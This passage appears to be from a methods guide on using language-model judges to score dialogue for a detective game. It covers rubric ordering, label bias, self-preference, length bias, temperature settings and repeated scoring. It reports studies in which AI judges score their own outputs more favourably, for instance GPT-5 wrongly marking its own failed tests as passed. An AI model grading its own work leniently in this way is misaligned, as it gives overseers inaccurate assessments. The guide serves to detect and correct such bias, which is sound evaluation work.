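For four levels, the same method gives eight orders, made up of the four rotations of 1-2-3-4 and the four of 4-3-2-1. Using just four of these (1-2-3-4, 2-1-4-3, 3-4-1-2 and 4-3-2-1) puts every score in every position once. Four is also within the range of three to five orders that produced most of the benefit in the five-level study.

Suppose Sarah answers the question about her keycard with "Mark has a card too." On the relevance scale for suspects, this is on the border between 3, an answer that any suspect could give, and 4, an answer that uses her relationship with Mark. An invented judge that can't decide, and so takes whichever of the two anchors comes later, would score it like this:

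| Order of the levels | Later anchor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3-4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2-1-4-3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3-4-1-2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4-3-2-1 | 3 | 3 |

The average is 3.5, and the disagreement shows that the line is borderline. If the developer used only the usual order, the judge would give the line a 4 every time and the developer would see no sign of doubt. "I was putting a folder back" should get a 3 in all four orders.

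Unlike reversing the scale, this test moves only the lines of the rubric, and each number keeps its meaning. It can detect a preference for certain positions, but it can't show whether the judge treats a high hallucination score as bad.

Neither balancing the orders nor averaging the two directions of a scale can restore differences that the judge has shrunk. Suppose the judge ignores the anchors and picks the last line of the scale on 20% of calls, and two designs should average 3.0 and 3.5. The usual order gives 3.2 and 3.6, and the balanced orders give 2.9 and 3.3. The gap is 0.4 in both cases instead of the true 0.5.

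Scoring all 240 responses in four orders takes 960 calls for each scale. A team could first try the four orders on about 40 responses. If the scores hardly change, one order will probably be enough for comparing the designs' averages. If many change, the team can use all four orders and have a person read the responses whose scores depend on the order.

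## Label bias and the limits of hiding the source

Shuffling deals with the order of the replies, but a prompt can also reveal where each reply came from. If a script for *The Interview* had passed on the names "baseline" and "new system", GPT-4o might have scored the names along with the dialogue. Label bias is a change in score caused by a name or source attached to a text whose wording stays the same. Figueiredo and Elumeze neutralised their labels to prevent it. Labels can reach a judge in several ways:

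| Label | How it gets into the prompt |
|---|---|
| Condition names, such as "baseline" | A script copies its column headings |
| Model names | The output file records which model wrote each line |
| "Your own reply" or "another model's reply" | A loop asks a model to assess and improve its own lines |
| "Human-written" or "AI-generated" | The task description explains the experiment |
| Filenames | The script quotes or attaches whole files |
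| The letters A and B | The prompt has to refer to two replies |

The letters don't identify a source, and judging each pair in both orders cancels their effect along with that of position.

### One selection, two labels

Labels are hard to study with generated prose, because a judge may also react to the writing style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by having models select ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story constraints from the same pool of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. Each constraint was a sentence describing an event, style, character or setting, so the models could differ only in which ones they picked. Their choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right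 model for 50.7% of the 300 selections, compared with 10% by chance.

The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria: originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the elements give each other meaning) and "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling). In the blind condition, the prompt named no source. Seven judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections, but some models had chosen better. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher, and nearly every other judge also rated them highly.

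Chae and colleagues estimated self-preference at 0.18 points after adjusting for each judge's severity and each model's skill at choosing. The estimate fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. When they kept all ten judges but let the effect vary between them, the 95% interval for the average effect ran from −0.08 to 0.44, so a modest preference remains possible.

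For the labelled condition, they gave each judge 40 pairs of selections that it had scored almost equally when blind. One selection in each pair was the judge's own and the other came from a different model. The judge scored each selection separately, with an opening sentence that attributed it either to the judge ("your own selection") or to "another language model". Each selection appeared with both labels, so half the labels were false. The average scores were:

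| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The self-label raised the average score by about 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. The increase ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality, and all ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label. On a scale from 1 to 4, a shift of the same relative size would be about 0.2 points. The two designs for *The Interview* differed by 0.16 to 0.35 points, so an effect that large could have created or hidden much of the difference.

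Compared with their blind scores, six judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own and lower when they were labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the "other" label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both. The direction of each change is less certain than the gap between the two labels, because the blind prompt had no opening sentence about the source. Llama's lower scores may be an effect of the extra sentence itself.

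A smaller test with research proposals suggests that the effect extends beyond story constraints. Another model first rewrote the proposals in a uniform style. On scales from 1 to 10, the self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A label can raise scores on one criterion and lower them on another, so a team can't correct for it by subtracting one constant from every score.

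### One text, six filenames

Even a filename can change a score. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) took four texts he had written and gave each one six names, such as "Document.md", "Document_from_Sergey.md" and "Document_from_Claude.md". GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing from 0 to 10. Each judge scored every combination of text and name 152 times, for a total of 10,944 scores.

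The average effects were small. Compared with no name or "Sergey", the names of AI models lowered scores by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, and raised them by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But the averages concealed larger effects on individual texts. The next table shows how much higher each judge scored a text carrying its own family's name than the same text carrying a rival's:

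| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Book extract | −0.14 | −0.56 | +0.04 |
| Overview of junior chess | −0.02 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Exam answer | −0.01 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
| Average | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Labelling the text with Claude Sonnet 5.5's own name lowered its score for the book extract by about half a point and raised its score for the exam answer by three quarters of a point, although the last row alone suggests the name had almost no effect. Such effects may largely cancel out when a developer compares two prompts over hundreds of lines, but they won't when an editor is deciding whether to keep one line.

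Four texts are too few to show how common such swings are, so Popov repeated the test with 90 texts by the three model families and two more filenames. This time all three judges scored texts with AI names 0.11 to 0.13 points below the same texts with human names. The label's effect again varied a lot from text to text. This variation made up 82% of the label-related variance for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a little over a third for the other two judges.

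Label bias also depends on how the text reaches the judge. Popov had to write the filename into the prompt because the service he used removed the names of uploaded files. In a small check with the exam answer and Claude as judge, Claude's name raised the score by 0.69 points this way. It made almost no difference when Popov sent the prompt through Claude's own software, and it lowered the score by 0.28 points when he uploaded a file. A team therefore has to test for label bias in the software it will use for scoring.

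### Real model names

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger shifts. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for ten titles. All three then judged the posts with no model names, with the true names and with two sets of false names. Changing the names moved the judges' votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points, and their ratings by up to 12 points out of 100.

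Posts generally got more votes under Claude's name and fewer under Gemini's. Gemini voted for its own posts 45% of the time when they had no names on them, 11% when they carried Gemini's name, and 51% when they carried Claude's. Claude voted for its own posts 60% of the time when they carried Claude's name and 18% when they carried Gemini's.

The voting format explains part of the effect's size. If a judge would score three posts 8.4, 8.3 and 8.1, taking 0.2 points from the first changes the winner. The ratings, which moved by at most 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, are a better comparison with Popov's results.

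It is also hard to tell what caused the shifts. When Claude votes for a post labelled "Claude", it may be favouring itself or a name with a good reputation. Gemini's votes suggest reputation, since it preferred Claude's name to its own. Under one set of false names, Gemini favoured posts labelled "Claude", and Claude favoured posts labelled "ChatGPT". Saraf and colleagues cite these as examples of judges favouring posts they believed to be their own, but the posts carried other models' names. Each judge had in fact written the posts it favoured, so it may have been responding to the text. The study also has only ten titles and no significance tests. Chae and colleagues avoided the problem of reputation by never naming a model.

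### Taking the labels out

This invented prompt contains four labels or hints:

> Evaluate the file sarah_baseline_v1.txt. It contains a reply that you generated with our baseline prompt. We want to know whether our new JSON system is better. Score the reply for relevance from 1 to 4.

The filename and the second sentence both identify the old design, "you generated" tells the judge that it wrote the reply, and the third sentence reveals which result the team is hoping for. A neutral version needs none of this:

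> Here are a case file, a conversation from a detective game and the suspect's latest reply. Score the reply for relevance from 1 to 4, using the rubric.

The script keeps a separate list that links each reply to its design. If the judge has to return an identifier, a random code such as "q7f2" is safer than "reply_001", because numbers may follow the order the team generated the designs in. The judge should also score each reply in a new conversation, because in the conversation that produced it, the reply appears as the model's own turn, which could act as a self-label.

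The reply itself may reveal its source. The JSON-plus-retrieval design could leave a bracket or a field name in the text, and the older prompt could leave stage directions. The simplest rule is to give the judge only the words that players of *The Interview* hear. If a stray bracket would reach the player, the team should record it as a fault before removing it.

None of the studies by Chae and colleagues, Popov, or Saraf and colleagues tested condition names such as "baseline", so they don't show how much such a name would change a score. Removing the name takes no extra work, however. Leaving out the source treats both designs equally, but it doesn't necessarily make the scores accurate. Popov's judges often scored texts with no informative name below the same texts with a person's name.

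### Swapping labels on purpose

A team can check for leaks before calling the judge by swapping the names of the two designs in its data and having the script rebuild all the prompts. If the script hides the labels properly, the prompt for each reply will be exactly the same as before.

To find out how much a label would matter, the team can add one deliberately and have the judge score every reply under both names. Suppose the averages are:

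| Reply written with | Labelled "baseline" | Labelled "new system" |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New prompt | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The new replies score only 0.1 points higher when both sets carry the same label. The label adds 0.2 points to either set, so with true labels the new prompt would appear to win by 0.3 points, with two thirds of that improvement coming from the label.

The team should also check how much individual scores change, because large shifts in opposite directions can average out, as they did for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some scores will change even when the label stays the same, so the team needs to score the responses twice under one label for comparison. For *The Interview*'s 240 responses, two labels and one repeat would take 720 calls for each scale. Popov's 10,944 calls cost about $36, though his prompts contained no rubric or case file.

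### What remains when the names are gone

Hiding who wrote a reply may not stop a judge from favouring text from its own model, a bias called self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so a high win rate for those answers doesn't prove self-preference.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues therefore compared different judges' rankings of the same answer in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). Eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. If the other seven judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, that model's self-preference is two places. Every judge ranks the same answer, so its quality can't account for the difference.

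All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest preference, at 2.94 places, and Qwen3.8-27B the weakest, at 0.32. On 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues also showed the judges the models' names. Self-preference was 1.24 places without the names and 1.15 with them, so hiding the names did not reduce it. This doesn't contradict Saraf and colleagues' finding about reputation, because if every judge moved Claude's answers up by one place on seeing the name, the difference between Claude's ranking of those answers and the other judges' rankings would stay the same.

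In the second part of the study, which is closer to a training simulation, the models played doctors in 200 conversations with a simulated patient and then ranked one another's performances. Self-preference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and did not clearly change as the conversation grew from two turns to eight.

Detailed criteria don't remove the bias. Ansari and colleagues found almost the same self-preference with a five-part rubric as without one. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found it even with yes-or-no criteria that a computer could check. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 judged whether programs passed a set of tests. It wrongly marked as passed 38% of the tests its own programs failed, but only about 2% of those failed by unrelated models' programs. On simple instructions such as "no commas", most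 judges also favoured their own output, though the effects were far smaller and mostly not significant. Of the judging formats compared on these instructions, pairwise comparison produced the strongest self-preference.

### Why judges favour their own text

One proposed cause of self-preference is self-recognition. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each output. On the programming tests, judges that recognised their own work were 1.88 times as likely to pass a failed output of their own as one from another model, compared with 0.72 times when they did not recognise it. On medical conversations, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. Chae and colleagues' experiment also fits this explanation, because telling judges that a selection was theirs raised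 its score. But if recognition were the main cause, revealing the names in Ansari and colleagues' study should have strengthened self-preference, and instead it weakened slightly.

Another proposed cause is familiarity. A text has low perplexity for a model when the model's word predictions give it a high probability. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, so a judge could favour its own text without recognising it.

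Familiarity seems to play some part in a judge's biases, but it can't explain everything. If it fully explained self-preference, the bias should disappear when a judge's own text and other models' texts are equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues tested this by grouping outputs by perplexity. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple instructions, but still 1.48 for programs. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, examined a different bias, the preference for answers in English, and found only a modest correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's choices.

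*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) argues that stronger models favour their own answers more, but that much of this preference is for answers that really are better, and so isn't bias. Harmful self-preference appears mainly when the judge itself does badly on the task.

In those cases the judge may simply be unsure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replacing that answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one. On general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 39% and other models' worse answers about 32%, so only 7 points were due to the answer being its own. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction. More remained for some larger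 models, such as Llama-3.3-70B, which kept 23 of its 65 points on a test of general knowledge.

The models in that study are mostly old, and uncertainty doesn't explain the newer results well. An unsure judge would rank answers more randomly, which would pull its own answers towards the middle. That would raise a weak model's answers and lower a strong model's. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers by the panel's ranking, yet it still ranked them almost one place higher than the other judges did.

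The remaining preference may arise because a model writes and judges by the same standard. If it has learned that a good answer is cautious, thorough and neatly organised, it will write such answers and also rank them highly. This would fit the difference between two studies. In Chae and colleagues' blind test, self-preference nearly vanished once the models could not choose the wording. In Popov's second study, which used whole texts without informative filenames, GPT-6.1 Sol favoured its own family's texts by 0.34 points and Gemini 4 Argon favoured its own by 0.55, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its family's texts down by 0.28. Whether such a standard is a bias depends on whether readers share it, and Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing their judges with doctors.

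### When a model scores its own dialogue

GPT-4o judged its own lines in *The Interview*, so its self-preference could have helped whichever design stayed closer to its usual style. A prompt that makes Sarah curt, evasive and slightly unpleasant may produce a better suspect, but the judge may give a higher score to the version that sounds more like a helpful assistant.

Self-preference matters more when a team compares two writing models, for example to replace GPT-4o. Suppose model A scores its own lines 3.4 and model B's lines 3.0, while model B scores A's lines 3.1 and its own 3.3. Each model rates its own lines higher, A by 0.4 and B by 0.2. Averaging the two judges' scores gives A a lead of 0.1, which is fair only if both judges favour themselves equally. Ansari and colleagues found that the strength of self-preference varied ninefold, so equal bias is a poor assumption.

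A judge that wrote none of the lines is a better choice. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for evaluation, but warns that some bias may remain because models share training data. Using a different model from the same family isn't enough. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to mark failed tests as passed when judging GPT-oss-120B, a model from its own family, as when judging unrelated models. Even a judge from a separate family may not be fully independent, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them.

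A panel of judges also helps. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts on the programs with a majority vote across five model families, the ratio for GPT-5's work fell from 20 to 4. They found that the judges' accuracy mattered more than the number of families. For a small game, the team could have a second judge from another family score about 40 replies from each design. If the two judges disagree about which design is better, the original result may depend on the choice of judge.

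The setup most vulnerable to bias is a loop in which a model writes a line, scores it and rewrites it until the score is high enough. Both the label identifying the line as the model's own and the model's own style in the line can affect the score. Each rewrite can bring the line closer to what the model scores highly without improving it for the player.

### Length and regular formatting

Judges also tend to reward longer text, whoever wrote it. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher among the eight, after controlling for question, judge, writer and position. In the patient conversations, text twice as long ranked 1.66 places higher after two turns and 3.00 places higher after six. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, because the rubric rewarded completeness and a longer medical answer can contain more useful facts. A study by Alvarez-Arenas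 and colleagues, which Ansari and colleagues cite, gives stronger evidence of bias, because long responses still got high scores when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

There is less evidence about formatting. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges may respond to the formatting of their own model's answers, but they did not test this. Formatting can affect people's judgments too. Popov cites a study in which papers looked better to readers when typeset in LaTeX, the standard software for technical papers. Spoken dialogue has no headings or bullet points, but it can be regular in other ways, for instance when every reply acknowledges the question, answers it and adds a polite closing sentence.

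Consider two versions of Sarah's lie about her keycard:

- "I lent Mark my card on Monday. He's forever losing his."
- "I understand why you're asking about the keycard, and I want to be as clear as I can. I lent Mark my card on Monday, because he's forever losing his, and I'm afraid that's really all I can tell you about it."

The second version makes the same claim in 42 words instead of 11. At 150 words a minute, the player waits 17 seconds for it instead of about 4, and Sarah sounds like a customer service agent. A judge reads the transcript without that delay and may score the longer line higher for addressing the question so fully. If short lines work better in a particular game, a judge biased towards length will favour the wrong design. The error is hard to notice because the longer lines also look more thorough on the page.

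To test whether the judge favors longer replies, the team can take 20 good short ones, add words that contribute no information or character, and have the judge score both versions. The padded versions shouldn't score higher, and on a scale that covers naturalness they should score lower. If they do score higher, the team can compare the designs using only replies of similar length, and report the average word count next to each design's score.

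Telling the judge to ignore length may not be enough, since similar instructions did little to reduce position bias. A script can enforce a word limit more reliably by rejecting any line over, say, 30 words before the judge sees it. The limit matters most when the game generates several candidate lines and keeps the one with the highest score, because even a slight preference for length will make the dialogue longer throughout the game.

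## Temperature zero and repeated scoring

The remaining precaution in *The Interview* was to fix the judge's temperature at 0. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and a score such as "3" is usually one token. Before each token, the model calculates a number called a logit for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits z_i into probabilities, and the temperature T sets how strongly the largest logit dominates:

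p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at T = 1 the judge gives one of Sarah's lines a 55% chance of a 3 and a 45% chance of a 4. The odds in favour of 3 are 1.22 to 1. At any other temperature they are 1.22 to the power 1/T:

| Temperature | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

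At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. The logits are the same at every temperature, so a judge that always outputs 3 at temperature 0 may still assign 4 a logit nearly as high.

The model that writes the dialogue has its own temperature. A scoring run should leave it at the game's setting, because otherwise the judge scores lines that players will not hear. If Figueiredo and Elumeze had set the writing model to 0 as well, most of their response pairs would have been close to identical, and the variation scale would have measured the effect of that setting. Fixing the judge's temperature does not reduce differences among the lines, so a character who improvises a lot still needs a large sample. A protocol that gives only one temperature should specify which model it applies to.

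### Why the output can still change at 0

The same prompt can produce different text at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding involves no random choice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

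Scores can vary at temperature zero partly because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's logits come from long sums, and a tiny difference in one of them can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher.

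Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation at temperature zero to changes in batch size. A server processes requests from many users together, and it splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The score for Sarah's line can therefore depend on how busy the service is. When the lab used software that adds in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions came out the same. Many engineers blame parallel processors, which may finish their work in a different order each time, but this mostly fails to explain the variation, since the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

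That software was slower, taking 42 seconds on a test job instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a later version with an average slowdown of about 34%. It also lets users fix the random seed, which makes runs above temperature 0 repeatable. Both solutions are for teams that run an open model on their own machines. Even on those machines, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the number or type of chips could alter greedy output. Users of a commercial service generally have neither option. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

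The risk probably depends on how much the judge writes before the score. If the score is its first token, rounding matters only when two scores are almost tied. If it writes a hundred words of feedback first, rounding can change any of those words, and the rest of the feedback may then follow a different argument. The NeurIPS paper on numerical sources found the problem worst in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

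### How much temperature 0 helps

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (June 2026) measured the effect on two small OpenAI judges. For each of 29 questions, each judge compared the same two replies 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. Here the flip rate is the share of runs that disagree with the judge's majority verdict, averaged over the questions.

| Judge | Flip rate at temperature 1 | Flip rate at temperature 0 |
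|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, flip rates for individual questions varied widely around the averages. Half the questions had flip rates of about 5% or less, while eight questions for each judge exceeded 20%. The two role-play questions were among the stable ones, which is mildly encouraging for game dialogue, though two questions is a very small sample. All the reply pairs were close in quality, which makes flips more likely.

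The paper attributes the flips that remained at temperature 0 to rounding and batching, but its design can't confirm this. The two replies swapped places at random between runs, so position bias contributes to the flip rates in both columns. A judge that always chose the first reply would be perfectly repeatable, yet it would favour each reply in about half the runs. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% on one question, which is what such a judge would produce.

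Pointwise scoring doesn't have this complication. The judges in the reversal study scored one text at a time, and they also changed some of their scores when rerun at temperature 0.

### What a fixed answer hides

Repeatability also has a cost. These three invented replies get only 3s and 4s from the judge at temperature 1:

| Reply | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 | Expected score | Score at temperature 0 |
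|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 45% | 3.45 | 3 |
| B | 45% | 55% | 3.55 | 4 |
| C | 95% | 5% | 3.05 | 3 |

The expected score is the average over many runs. For reply A, it is 3 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.45 = 3.45. Scoring at temperature 0 widens the gap between replies A and B from 0.1 to a full point, and removes the 0.4-point gap between A and C.

These rounding errors partly cancel in the average when the replies are varied, but not when most replies fall on the same side of a boundary. Suppose every line from an old prompt resembles C and every line from a new one resembles A. Both prompts average exactly 3.00, with no spread, and scoring more lines won't reveal the improvement. This could matter for *The Interview*, where the judge probably gave a 3 for variation in most cases. Some of those 3s may have leaned towards 2 and others towards 4.

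Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the general argument. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, splits the score of item i into two parts, s_i = x_i + ε_i. Here x_i is the item's expected score and ε_i is the random part that changes from run to run, with variance σ_i². With n independent items, the variance of the average score is:

(Var(x) + E[σ_i²]) / n

Scoring each item K times and averaging the scores divides the second term by K. Nothing the evaluator does to the scores can reduce the first term, which reflects real differences between items.

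Miller's examples concern models answering true-or-false questions, but they also apply to a judge that decides whether each reply keeps Sarah's secret. Suppose the chance of a "yes" is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across replies. At temperature 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and the average random variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes a certain yes and every other chance a certain no. This removes the random variance but triples Var(x) to 1/4, so a single score per reply is no more precise than before. Scoring each reply four times would halve the total variance at temperature 1, but it would not help at temperature 0 because all four scores would be the same.

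The second example has a worse result. If the replies' chances of a yes are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average chance is 67%. But three quarters of the replies have a chance above one half, so the judge at temperature 0 gives a yes to 75% of replies. The total variance of a single score falls slightly, from 0.22 to 0.19, but the scores now have the wrong average.

Miller allows one exception, when the aim is to study the model at the new temperature. If a game will use a judge at temperature 0 to filter its lines during play, the developer should test that judge at 0. Temperature 0 is also convenient for debugging a scoring script, because most changes in the output will then come from changes in the script.

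### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

If the service returns the probability of each score token, a team can get a precise score without rounding by taking the mean of the judge's distribution, Σ k · p_k. Reply A then gets 3.45 from a single call. Miller recommends this for evaluations in which the model answers immediately, because it removes the random part of the variance without changing the temperature.

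Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with the most likely score on two collections of human preferences, using four judges and several scoring formats. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored each reply separately from 1 to 9 and gave no explanation, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

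Much of the gain came from ties. When only the most likely score was used, GPT-4o gave both replies the same score in 17% of pairs, and Llama did so in 35%. In about 70% of those ties, the mean score was higher for the reply that people preferred. Greedy decoding loses this information because it keeps only the most likely score.

Asking the judge to explain itself before scoring weakens the method. On RewardBench, explaining first reduced the spread of GPT-4o's pointwise score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length. Once the judge has written that Sarah dodges the question, a low score is almost certain, although another run might have started with how she shifts the blame. The probabilities then describe the score that fits one explanation. With explanations, the mean's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7% for the small Llama judge, but only from 88.0% to 87.4% for GPT-4o.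 A team that wants written feedback can request it in a second call, or sample several explanations and average the scores.

Sampling also works when the service doesn't return probabilities. The average of K scores at temperature 1 slowly approaches the mean of the distribution as K grows. To tell A from B with 80% power, a team would need nearly 400 scores of each, which is a good reason to treat two such lines as equal.

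Higher temperatures make single scores much less steady. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a judge rated how flattering 30 responses were, five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a response's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. But the average scores ranked the responses equally well at all three temperatures, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.88 with the intended level of flattery. The responses were easy to rank because they came from three levels that were far apart, and two versions of the same suspect would be a harder test.

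### Why repeats are not new evidence

If a judge at temperature 0 gives a line a 3 in all ten runs, this shows only that 3 was the most likely score each time. It is not equivalent to agreement among ten raters, because the judge would give the same ten scores whether the probability of a 3 was 51% or 99%. The judge would also repeat any misreading of the rubric in all ten runs.

Treating the ten scores as separate data points makes a comparison look far more certain than it is. Didenko and colleagues call this pseudoreplication and give the standard correction from survey research, the design effect 1 + ρ(K − 1), where ρ is the correlation between repeated scores of the same item. Dividing the number of scores by it gives the number of independent scores they are worth. Take 120 replies scored ten times each, or 1,200 scores:

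- At temperature 0, with ρ at 0.95, they are worth about 126 independent scores.
- At temperature 1, with ρ at 0.55, they are worth about 200.

The second value of ρ comes from *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where 55.3% of the variance in pointwise scores was between questions and the rest was noise within them. Even unlimited repeats would raise the total only to about 218, since the team would still have 120 replies. The safe procedure is to average the repeats for each reply, then calculate the standard error from those averages. If both prompts answered the same scripted inputs, as in *The Interview*, the team should calculate the difference in score between the prompts for each input and analyse those differences.

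### How many repeats to run

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single run at temperature 1 matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to 90%, and 11 runs raised it to 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%. The paper recommends at least ten runs at temperature 0, but these figures come from runs at temperature 1, and at temperature 0 most of the ten runs would give the same output.

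A developer who wants to compare two prompts usually gains more from new replies. Suppose the expected scores of one prompt's replies have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the judge adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4:

| Replies | Scores per reply | Judge calls | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.083 |
| 60 | 2 | 120 | 0.074 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 0.067 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 0.058 |

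Scoring 120 replies once each is more precise than scoring 60 replies ten times each, and it takes a fifth as many judge calls. The 60 additional replies should answer new questions from the player, because several answers to one question tend to resemble each other.

When repeated scoring is worthwhile, each repeat should change something that shouldn't affect the score, such as the order of the rubric levels. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. The study of rubric order also found that changing the order helped far more than repeating the same order. Scoring each reply four times, once with each balanced order of the four-level rubric, averages out both random noise and position bias.

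An editor with a pass mark, by contrast, has to decide on each line separately. If the pass mark is 3 and the judge gives a line a 3 in 55% of runs and a 2 in the rest, a majority vote of 11 runs will pass the line only 63% of the time. Three to five scores are enough to show that the line is borderline, and the editor can then read it.

### When the service fixes the temperature

Many current models do not accept a temperature of 0. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities unless they turn off the model's reasoning. Developers can turn off reasoning in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in the stronger GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that replaces GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna can keep *The Interview*'s temperature of 0 only by turning off reasoning.

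Anthropic also restricts temperature on some models. Its API returns an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, according to its platform notes. For Claude Fable 5.1, temperature must be 1.0 or left unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still appears to accept other values, since Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) mention requests that set them. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, marks temperature as "Cannot be modified" for a model that supports reasoning, but it remains adjustable on the company's older series. Open-weight models on a team's own server have no such restriction.

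Some teams call a model through an intermediary, which could drop an unsupported setting without returning an error. The team may then report "temperature 0" for a judge that never ran at 0. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists sampling parameters, which include temperature, among the features removed for Claude Sonnet 5. Sending one prompt 20 times costs little, and widely scattered scores would reveal the mistake.

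With the temperature fixed and the probabilities hidden, repeated scoring is the only way to estimate the judge's expected score. The protocol then has to report how much the scores varied, since "temperature 0" no longer stands in for that information. An invented entry for a new run of *The Interview* might read:

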